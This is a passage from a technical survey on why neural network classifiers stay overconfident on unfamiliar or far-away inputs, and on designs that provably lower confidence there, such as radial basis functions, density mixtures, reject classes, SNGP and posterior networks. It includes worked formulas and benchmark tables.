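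confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖φ‖(c + 1/(K − 1)))).

For ten classes, the formula gives:

| Input | Length of φ | Largest cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.95 | 0.9998 |
| Weaker features | 5 | 0.95 | 0.957 |
| Unusual combination | 10 | 0.5 | 0.980 |
| Weaker and unusual | 5 | 0.5 | 0.702 |
| The previous input, ten times as large | 50 | 0.5 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last row assumes a ReLU network without biases, in which scaling up the input lengthens φ but doesn't change its direction. An unfamiliar image of ordinary magnitude gives a shorter φ, a lower cosine or both. Scaling up the same image lengthens φ without limit, so the confidence approaches 1 however unusual the combination of features is.

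The even spread of the weight vectors matters too. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three of the ten digits while holding the last layer's weights fixed in various arrangements. All the networks classified about 99.5% of digits correctly. But when the unfamiliar images showed clothing, confidence separated them well from digits only if the weight vectors were evenly spread or left trainable. Uneven vectors leave a smaller region of low confidence for unfamiliar inputs to land in.

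For a broad search, they also shrank the digits to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels, which allows 2⁸¹ possible pictures, and sampled 2²⁷ of them (about 134 million) at random. The pictures with the highest confidence in each class contained rough traces of the right digit, which supports the idea that the network responds to features of its classes. But the search doesn't show how low confidence is on the other pictures, and the sample covers only about one in 10¹⁶ of the possible pictures.

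### When confidence fails to separate unfamiliar images

An unfamiliar image can get high confidence because its features lie in a region that contains no training images but where one logit is much larger than the others. It can also get high confidence because its features coincide with those of a training image, in which case no method that uses only the last hidden layer can tell the two images apart.

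To compare these causes, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five datasets and used images from the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They scored each image first by the entropy of its class probabilities, then by the estimated density of training images around it in feature space. They attributed the improvement in AUROC from using density to the first cause and to ordinary ambiguity between classes. They attributed the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC to coinciding features. The table gives both differences in hundredths of AUROC.

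| Training set | Empty regions and ambiguity | Coinciding features |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

They concluded that coinciding features do more harm than extrapolation. This is true on average and for the three colour datasets, but extrapolation does more harm for digits and clothing. The values in the second column may also be too high, because they include any error in the density estimate.

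Pre-training greatly reduced both problems. In the same comparison, networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had an average AUROC of 0.995 for entropy and 1.000 for density. But those five datasets included satellite images, pets and flowers, which are easy to tell apart.

### Predictions move towards a constant

Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions tend to approach the constant prediction with the lowest average training loss. For an ordinary classifier, this prediction matches the class frequencies in the training data.

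They tested eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it from the training set. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell the two apart, and 1 meant it always could. They also measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant. Across the datasets, this distance generally fell as the score rose.

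With balanced classes, uniform probabilities on unfamiliar inputs could mean that a network's predictions are moving towards the best constant or, more simply, that all its outputs are shrinking towards zero. To distinguish the two, researchers trained networks with other losses, for which the best constant isn't zero. Some networks predicted a number together with its variance, and the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs. Others predicted the reward for each possible answer under the scheme described earlier. With ten equally common classes, the best constant is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for every class, and the predictions moved towards that value.

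This makes the choice of loss useful in practice. In the reward example, abstaining is always worth 0, which is the highest value at the constant, so a network that picks the answer with the highest predicted reward abstains more often as inputs become less familiar. On four datasets, such networks earned clearly more reward on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary classifiers, which always chose a class. This comparison favors the new method, because an ordinary classifier could also abstain if it used a confidence threshold.

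### Shrinking features and the biases that remain

Kang and colleagues found that, after training, each weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. Less of an unfamiliar input's feature vector lies along those directions, so multiplying by the matrix gives a smaller result. This reduction compounds from layer to layer. If each of ten layers passes on 80% as much signal as it would for a familiar input, the final signal is about 11% as strong as a familiar input's.

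Biases don't depend on the input, so they make up more of the output as the signal shrinks. When the signal at a late layer was set to zero, the output computed from the remaining biases was close to the best constant prediction. The same pattern appeared in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

Their theorem supports part of this account in a simplified setting. It covers ReLU networks with two classes, L layers and no biases, trained by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on inputs of length at most 1. Earlier results suggest that in deep, wide networks this training makes each weight matrix respond almost entirely to one direction. Suppose the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average length of at most ε along that direction in some layer. Theorem 4.1 then bounds the average size of the output, up to a constant factor, by

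C₀(ε + r),

where C₀ limits how much all the layers together can enlarge an input, and r is C₂^(−1/L), for some constant C₂, times a factor that is never below 1.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs miss the important direction. Their measurements support this, but the theorem doesn't prove it. If C₂ is fixed, the printed bound also adds nothing for very deep networks, where they expect the effect to be strongest. As the network gets deeper, C₂^(−1/L) tends to 1, so r doesn't vanish, and the output for an input of length at most 1 can't exceed C₀ anyway.

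If the last layer has a bias, training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples with the smallest lead for the correct class. The bias matches the class frequencies only if these examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set. If 90% of patients are healthy but half of these examples are sick patients, the bias is zero, and an input with no signal gets a probability of 0.5 for each class instead of 0.9 for healthy and 0.1 for sick.

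### How this fits with the scaling theorem

Kang and colleagues assume that inputs have length at most 1, so their result doesn't conflict with that of Hein and colleagues. Without biases, the network's output scales with its input, so f(αx) = αf(x). Suppose a familiar input of length 1 has a logit gap of 8, giving a confidence of 0.9997, and an unfamiliar one has a gap of 0.5, giving 0.62. Multiplying the unfamiliar input by 20 raises its gap to 10 and its confidence to 0.99995, but its length is then 20, which Kang and colleagues exclude. Both results can hold for the same network because Kang and colleagues compare different content at a similar scale, while Hein and colleagues change the scale of the same content.

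*Exactness at Inference* instead limits divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, because softmax probabilities can't diverge. It suggests that little more than the bias remains when an input is sufficiently distant. The bias explanation fails for an unnormalised ReLU classifier if "distant" refers to scale, because the classifier's logits diverge even though its probabilities can't.

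The same paper argues that returning to a constant can be more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to question a plausible mid-range value than an absurd one. This is a concern for a network that predicts a patient's blood pressure. The risk is lower for a classifier with balanced classes, because the constant it returns to has visibly low confidence.

### Exceptions to the pattern

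Adversarial images are the clearest exception. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to cause mistakes, the predictions moved away from the constant. The altered digits produced larger activations than the originals in every layer, probably because the attack pushes the features towards directions the weights respond to.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how well confidence distinguishes clean images from attacked ones across 14 image models. The AUROC was 0.370 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2 steps out of 255, 0.105 at 4 steps and 0.023 at 8. At 8 steps, an attacked image almost always had higher confidence than a clean one. Checking whether the prediction stayed the same after small changes to the image worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.80 at 4 steps, but an attack designed to defeat that check reduced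 it to 0.09.

Unfamiliar inputs reduce a network's confidence only when what makes them unfamiliar also removes features the network has learned, so exceptions can occur without an attack. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict people's ages from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding *impulse noise*, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it and raised the predicted ages. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise contained a strong version of a learned feature.

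The evidence is also weaker for text than for images. Only one of the eight datasets contained text, in the form of Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection could explain part of the drop in confidence.

### Current image classifiers

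Recent tests show that confidence still separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones better when the two are very different. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports how well confidence detected five sets of images unfamiliar to an ImageNet classifier. The AUROC was 0.884 on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, but only 0.721 on SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble those in ImageNet. The average across the five sets was 0.816.

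In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) assembled an even harder set from mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 validation images that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled "electric ray". The table shows how well confidence separated these images from correctly included ones for five of the eight classifiers they tested. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

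| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | AUROC of confidence | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 84.9% | 0.718 | 85.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 0.755 | 78.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3% | 0.735 | 77.3% |
| DINOv3-7B | 90.1% | 0.753 | 80.2% |
| EVA02-L | 91.5% | 0.744 | 70.5% |

The newer networks are much more accurate than ResNet50, but their confidence is only slightly better for detecting these images. A detector that compares an image's features with those of each class raised the AUROC for EVA02-L to 0.842. The same network reached 0.998 on plant photographs with its best detector, so these images remain hard to detect mainly because they are similar to the known classes.

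The set may also be more familiar than it appears. Its images were collected the same way as the training photographs, so the training photographs probably contain similar mistakes. If so, training rewarded high confidence on some very similar images.

Larger pre-trained networks did help with the somewhat easier unfamiliar images in the ImageNet-OOD collection. In tests by Li and colleagues, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 83.2% of the unfamiliar ones for a ResNet-18, 69.6% for a large ConvNeXt V2 and 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 network.

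Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, attribute such failures to information in the features that confidence doesn't capture. A common vision transformer has 768 features in its last hidden layer, but small changes in them affect confidence only along one direction and have almost no effect along the other 767. Any single score that varies smoothly with 768 features has the same property, not just softmax confidence, so the number of missed directions alone is little evidence for this explanation.

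In their experiments, they measured how far an image's features lie from those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, after removing the directions in which the training features vary most. They then combined this distance with confidence. The combination ranked correct predictions above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as unusual viewpoints and artistic renderings, and small where confidence already worked well. So the features contain some evidence of unfamiliarity that confidence doesn't reflect.

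### Current language classifiers

For language models, the constant that predictions return to can depend on particular training examples. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) examined models after *fine-tuning* (further training on a specific task). On unfamiliar questions, their answers approached the typical answers to the fine-tuning examples that had also been unfamiliar to the model. Changing only how these examples were handled in training changed the default. Models guessed at random on unfamiliar questions with one reward function and abstained with another.

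Without such training, a classifier's default prediction on unfamiliar inputs may still be too confident. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave four language models symptom descriptions that fitted none of the six available classes. Uniform probabilities over six classes have an entropy of 2.58 bits, and an even split between two classes has 1 bit. The entropy of the probabilities computed from the models' logits averaged 1.0 to 2.1 bits, depending on the model. The models were therefore uncertain but still favoured some classes, though none fitted.

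*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested models that sort users' requests by intent. Some of the requests fit none of the listed categories. One hosted model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.921, better than most of the image results above. The benchmark then set each model's threshold so that about 5% of the accepted in-scope requests would be misclassified. The table shows what the models accepted.

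| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Out-of-scope requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 92% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87% | 16.5% |
| Nimble-9B | 66% | 3.0% |
| Kev-9B | 61% | 1.5% |

The hosted model still accepted almost a third of the requests it should have rejected, because a threshold chosen to limit errors on familiar requests may not work for unfamiliar ones. The two models that accepted very few out-of-scope requests also rejected more than a third of the legitimate ones.

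The results also depend on how the benchmark reads a language model's confidence. Gemma-4-31B accepted 33.0% of the out-of-scope requests when the benchmark used the probabilities the model wrote out as text, and 65.5% when it used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, which were often close to 1.

Adding an explicit "out of scope" option, like the reject class discussed earlier, helped the hosted model. It chose that option for 58.5% of the out-of-scope requests and 0.3% of the in-scope ones. With a new threshold, it accepted 19.5% of the out-of-scope requests instead of 31.0%, and still handled 92.5% of the in-scope ones. The option was less useful for several smaller models, which chose it for at most 16.5% of the out-of-scope requests.

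## Which classifiers provably have low confidence far away, and at what cost?

Several designs provably avoid high confidence far from the training data. Each adds a quantity that depends on distance from the data and eventually overrides the logits. Some use the distance between inputs, which makes it possible to calculate how far from the data the prediction becomes nearly uniform. Others use the distance between hidden features, which suits images and text better but weakens the guarantee, because an input unlike the training data can still have similar hidden features. These designs lower accuracy by between almost nothing and about five percentage points. Most of the guarantees provide little assurance for inputs just outside the training data.

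### Radial basis functions

A *radial basis function* is a bump centred on one point. The networks that Hein and colleagues analysed have one bump, exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), for each training input xₗ. A larger γ makes the bumps narrower. The logit of each class is a weighted sum of all the bumps.

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. No bump is then higher than exp(−γr²) at x. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. No logit gap can exceed A·exp(−γr²), which shrinks to zero as x moves away. By Theorem 3.2, every class probability is within ε of 1/K once

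r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

This condition keeps every gap below log(1 + Kε), so softmax gives each class a probability of at most (1 + Kε)/K = 1/K + ε. A similar argument gives the lower bound.

With γ = 1, A = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.2. Raising A to 10,000 increases it only to 3.4, because the distance depends on A only through its logarithm. The result holds in every direction but assumes that the logits have no biases. With biases, the probabilities would tend to the softmax of the biases, which could equal the class frequencies.

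Choosing γ is difficult. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of a digit moves the image by about 2.8. With γ = 1, the network would give all ten classes nearly equal probabilities for the noisy image, though a person could still read the digit. With γ = 0.01, the distance required for such low confidence rises to 21.6. The greatest possible distance between two such images is 28, so the guarantee would cover very few valid images.

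### Mixing the classifier with density models

Hein and colleagues thought density models were a less promising remedy because some of them assign high density to unfamiliar images. Within a year, Alexander Meinke and Hein built a density model into a classifier in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. They chose Gaussian mixtures, which are cruder than modern image generators but have densities that they could control far from the data.

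Their method trains an ordinary network together with two mixtures of 100 Gaussians each. One models the training images and the other models a large collection of miscellaneous images. Let r now be the first density at x divided by the second, and let sₖ be the network's softmax probability for class k. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the final probability is

pₖ = (r·sₖ + 1/K) / (r + 1).

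This is a weighted average of the network's prediction and the uniform one. The most probable class stays the same, but its probability moves towards 1/K as r falls. Since sₖ is at most 1,

confidence ≤ (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

However fast the network's logits grow, they can't raise this limit. It remains to show that r goes to zero. Take one Gaussian of width σ for familiar images and one of width θ for the others, with the same centre. At distance d from the centre, r is proportional to

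exp(−(d²/2)(1/σ² − 1/θ²)),

which vanishes if θ is larger than σ. With full mixtures, the same argument works if every Gaussian for the miscellaneous images is wider than every Gaussian for the familiar ones. Training could violate this condition, so the method resets the widths after each step to keep a ratio of at least 2.

With many features, the combined confidence falls abruptly with distance. For 784 features, σ = 1 and θ = 2, most inputs drawn from the narrower Gaussian lie about 28 from its centre. With ten classes and a network confidence of 1, the combined confidence is still practically 1 at distance 37, but falls to 0.886 at 38 and 0.100 at 39.

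Theorem 3.1 also gives a distance beyond which the confidence should be at most (1 + ε)/K. The printed distance is too short because its last term lacks a factor of √2, but this error does not affect the limit of 1/K. With a single feature, one training point at the common centre, the same widths and ten classes, the formula puts the confidence at no more than 0.101 from distance 3.16. The confidence there can be 0.14, and it falls to 0.101 only at 4.47.

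Meinke and Hein also proved an upper bound on confidence that holds throughout a ball around any input. It combines the highest possible value of the familiar density in the ball with the lowest possible value of the other density. For each of 200 noise images, they found the largest ball in which this bound keeps their classifier's confidence below 1.1/K. They then searched these balls for images that other networks classified confidently. On all five datasets, every search against an ordinary network found an image with higher confidence than the network's median test image. For ACET, which is trained against such searches but has no guarantee, 3.0% of searches succeeded on house numbers, 3.5% on CIFAR-100 and none on the other three.

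| Training set | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, combined model | Test images with confidence below 1.1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0 |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 25.9% | 1.3% |

The paper reports no loss of test accuracy, which is roughly true except on CIFAR-100. Another drawback, shown in the last column, is that about one in twenty CIFAR-10 test images gets a nearly uniform prediction, so a system with a confidence threshold would hand it to a person even when the top class is right.

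The densities provide the guarantee but contribute little to performance on ordinary unfamiliar pictures. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on pictures of classrooms, the combined model raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.982. *Outlier exposure*, which trains a network towards uniform predictions on the same miscellaneous images without a density model, raised it to 0.986.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

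A reject class with an ordinary logit need not win far away, as the scaling theorem showed. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the formula for that logit. If φ is the output of the last hidden layer, their extra class has the logit

Σⱼ uⱼφⱼ² + b,

where training must keep every weight uⱼ positive. The original classes have the usual logits, which are linear in φ. When the features grow, their squares grow faster.

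By Theorem 4, the probability of an original class cannot tend to 1 in any network with this extra class. A stronger result also holds, because the original class's lead over the extra class has one upper limit for all inputs. If class k has weights wₖⱼ, feature j adds wₖⱼφⱼ − uⱼφⱼ² to the lead, and this contribution is at most wₖⱼ²/(4uⱼ). The limit can be very loose. With 100 features, wₖⱼ = 1 and uⱼ = 0.01, it is 2,500, apart from the biases.

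For ReLU networks, Theorem 6 also shows that the probability of the extra class tends to 1 along almost every ray. It assumes that the matrix V of the last hidden layer has no identical rows in any region. A layer that ends in ReLU rarely satisfies this, because any two units that are off both have rows of zeros. But the proof needs only one feature that keeps growing. The result doesn't carry over to a transformer that normalises just before its last layer, because its features stay bounded.

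To see how the probability moves, suppose one feature φ stays below 4 on the training data, classes A and B have logits φ and 0, and the extra class has logit 0.05φ² − 5.

| φ | Probability of A | Probability of the extra class |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.223 | 0.777 |
| 30 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Far from the training data, the classifier is almost certain that the input belongs to none of its classes. Discarding the extra class and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1 would bring back the overconfidence, because A's lead over B still grows with distance.

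Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images. They tested it on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six sets of valid images, four of unfamiliar pictures and two of noise. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The middle columns show the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Method | Scaled-up noise accepted | Valid unfamiliar images accepted | Accuracy |
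|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 77.2% | 77.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 60.2% | 77.1% |
| Extra class, linear logit | 20% | 27.5% | 73.6% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0% | 25.9% | 71.9% |
| The same, added by fine-tuning | 0% | 39.5% | 76.8% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0% | 66.0% | 77.3% |

The 20% for the linear extra class is an average over five training runs with an error bar of 20 points, as would happen if one run accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none. Whether the extra class or an ordinary class scores highest far from the training data depends largely on chance. Squaring the features removes this randomness but contributes little to the results on valid images, where the linear version does almost as well. On CIFAR-100, training from scratch with squared features lowers accuracy by 5.4 points. Fine-tuning an existing network lowers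 it by only half a point but accepts more unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the drops are 1.4 and 0.4 points.

Some classifiers still use an explicit reject option, such as the "out of scope" option in the 2026 benchmark of request classifiers described earlier. No such theorem covers the models tested in that benchmark.

### Gaussian processes on hidden features

A Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel gives uncertain predictions far from its training inputs, but it often predicts poorly from raw pixels because its distance measure can't adapt to the data. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) instead replace a deep network's last linear layer with a Gaussian process that measures distance between hidden features. They call the method SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian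 process).

Far from all the training features, the kernel values vanish, so the mean of every logit returns to 0 and its variance returns to its value before training. All classes are then alike, so the averaged probabilities are uniform. For this to hold far from the training inputs as well, distant inputs must have distant features.

Liu and colleagues obtain this from residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If g changes by at most a times the change in its input, with a below 1, the triangle inequality gives

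(1 − a)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x − x′‖.

These factors multiply across blocks. To keep *a* small, the method applies *spectral normalisation*: after each training step, it estimates how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector and shrinks the matrix if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten blocks with a = 0.5, the distance between two inputs could shrink to about a thousandth of its original size or grow about 58-fold. The printed proposition also allows a = 1, but then the lower factor is zero and the claim fails. For example, if g(x) = −x, the block maps every input to the same point.

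Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, add the condition that inputs and features have the same number of dimensions. Image networks usually reduce the number of dimensions, so the proposition doesn't cover most of them. Liu and colleagues describe strict preservation of distance as "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice and aim for an approximate version. They also hope to preserve differences in meaning between inputs, but spectral normalisation controls the ordinary distance between vectors.

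SNGP's output layer also differs from the one the theorem covers. An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it with 1,024 cosines of random combinations of the features. Cosines are bounded but don't fade with distance, so the confidence cannot tend to 1 but generally doesn't settle either, as in the sine networks discussed earlier. Far away, the cosine terms usually cancel in large part, so the mean logit of a class is typically about 1/32 of the length of its weight vector, though it can approach √2 times that length. Low confidence is therefore likely at most distant points, but the theorem for exact Gaussian processes doesn't guarantee it for SNGP as used in practice.

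The method does well in experiments. The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting CIFAR-100 images. The detection score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy | Detection score | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.859 | 5.2 |
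| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.905 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.6% | 0.888 | 38.1 |

Liu and colleagues calculated these scores from an uncertainty measure other than confidence because it worked better for their method. On a language task that involved sorting requests by intent, SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests from 0.897 to 0.969. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but adds that it cannot capture the disagreement between separately trained networks that an ensemble reveals.

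### Posterior networks

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, also work with hidden features but estimate their density. An encoder network turns the input into a short feature vector z. A linear layer predicts class probabilities from z, and a *normalising flow*, a network that represents a probability density, estimates how common such features were in training. Multiplying the density by a constant gives n, the amount of evidence for the prediction. The final probabilities are

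(n₀ × prior + n × prediction) / (n₀ + n),

where n₀ is a fixed weight for the prior. Suppose the prior is uniform over ten classes, n₀ is 1 and the network predicts a class with probability 0.99. The final probability is 0.989 if n = 1,000, 0.545 if n = 1 and 0.109 if n = 0.01. The designer chooses the prior, so the model could fall back on class frequencies instead.

Theorem 1 states that, with a ReLU encoder, the density at the features of αx tends to zero for almost every x as α grows, so the prediction returns to the prior. Once α is large enough, αx stays in one linear region of the encoder, where the features are affine in α and so move away without limit. The density must then tend to zero. The theorem assumes that the density's slope is bounded, so if the density kept returning to some fixed height, each return would contribute at least a fixed amount of probability, and the total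 would exceed 1.

The same growth that makes an ordinary ReLU classifier certain therefore makes this one uncertain. An encoder that ends in tanh or layer normalisation would lose the guarantee, since its features would stay in a bounded set where the density could remain high. The theorem also assumes that the rows of the encoder's V are linearly independent in every region, a much stronger condition than having no identical rows, but the proof requires only one feature that keeps growing, as with the extra class.

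The model needs no unfamiliar images for training and runs the network only once per prediction. An earlier version, PostNet, needed a separate density for each class.

### Feature collapse

The coinciding features described earlier are an example of *feature collapse*, in which a network gives distinct inputs the same or nearly the same features. Suppose a classifier takes inputs (x₁, x₂), but training has left it with a single feature, z = x₁. The inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1000) then both have z = 0.5, so a Gaussian process or density model applied to z would treat the second as familiar if it treated the first as familiar.

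This is consistent with the theorem for posterior networks, because scaling the whole input (0.5, 1000) also scales x₁, so the feature eventually leaves the range seen in training. But a single wrong entry in a table changes x₂ alone, and the confidence would not fall however large x₂ became. The extra class with squared features has the same problem. Radial basis functions on the inputs and Meinke and Hein's mixtures avoid it because both use x₂ directly.

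Some collapse is unavoidable in image networks. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and no continuous function can map all such images to a few hundred features without giving some of them identical features. Collapse is also part of what makes a classifier useful. Moving a dog by a few pixels may change many pixel values by a large amount, but a good network's features should change little. However, as more kinds of change have little effect on the features, there are more ways for an unfamiliar input to go undetected.

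Liu and colleagues saw the effect in a toy problem with two inputs and two moon-shaped classes. A deep network with a Gaussian process but no spectral normalisation remained confident far from the data, probably because its hidden layers had discarded information it didn't need to separate the moons. With spectral normalisation, the uncertainty grew with distance from the data, much as it did for a Gaussian process on the raw inputs.

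### Just outside the data

A theorem about the limit along a ray does not constrain any bounded region. We could take any classifier, leave it unchanged up to a distance of one million, and make its predictions uniform beyond that. The modified classifier would satisfy the theorem and behave exactly as before on every realistic input.

The example with the extra class shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Its training data ended at φ = 4, but the confidence rose beyond that point and was still 0.993 at φ = 20. The infinite-feature extension for Bayesian networks can also take a long distance to lower the confidence. ReLU networks built from bumps can give uniform predictions right outside a chosen region, but someone has to choose the region well.

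Experiments confirm that a classifier can reject inputs far from its training data and still accept unfamiliar ones nearby. The CIFAR-100 network with squared features rejected all the scaled-up noise, but when Rashid and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, it accepted 80.5% of them, compared with 79.2% for the ordinary network. The Gaussian mixture on features also rejected all the noise but accepted 92.8% of the photographs.

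Bounds with an explicit distance are more informative. The theorem for radial basis functions and the certified balls of Meinke and Hein both apply at finite distances, and the balls even contain valid images. But both rely on distances between pixel values, so they cover noise much better than photographs of unfamiliar objects.

### A separate check

For a table of measurements, a simpler method gives a stronger guarantee. It records the smallest and largest training value in each column and replaces the classifier's prediction with a uniform one whenever an entry falls outside its column's range. Confidence is exactly 1/K for every input outside the ranges, at any distance and in any direction. The classifier needs no retraining, and the check takes almost no time. The check would catch the creatinine value in the wrong unit, because that value was far above anything in the training data.

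The range check can reject some ordinary rows. If a new row comes from the same distribution as the n training rows, a given entry falls outside its column's training range with probability at most 2/(n + 1). With 20 columns and 10,000 training rows, the check therefore rejects at most 0.4% of ordinary rows. With 588 columns and 20,000 training rows, the limit is 5.9%, so wider ranges would be sensible.

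A range check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a newborn's age with an adult's weight. A density model can catch some of these, but it must be accurate for the inputs the classifier receives. Meinke and Hein cite evidence that several kinds of image generator assign high density to unfamiliar images. The Gaussian mixture in the CIFAR-100 table is also a separate check, since it scores the features of an ordinary network without changing that network's 77.3% accuracy. It easily detects inputs whose scale is far from that of the training data, but is weak at detecting unfamiliar content.

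Better detectors will not remove the difficulty entirely. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, no algorithm that sees only labelled familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every distribution of unfamiliar inputs, however much data it sees. This becomes possible under some restrictions on the distributions and the available classifiers.

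One obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs is that they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a digit classifier sometimes receives handwritten letters, and some of them look like a 1. The best detector accepts anything that looks like a 1 if such letters are rare, but rejects it if they are much more common than real 1s. The training digits are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which detector to use. Low confidence far from the training data is an easier goal because the designer can decide in advance what counts as far.
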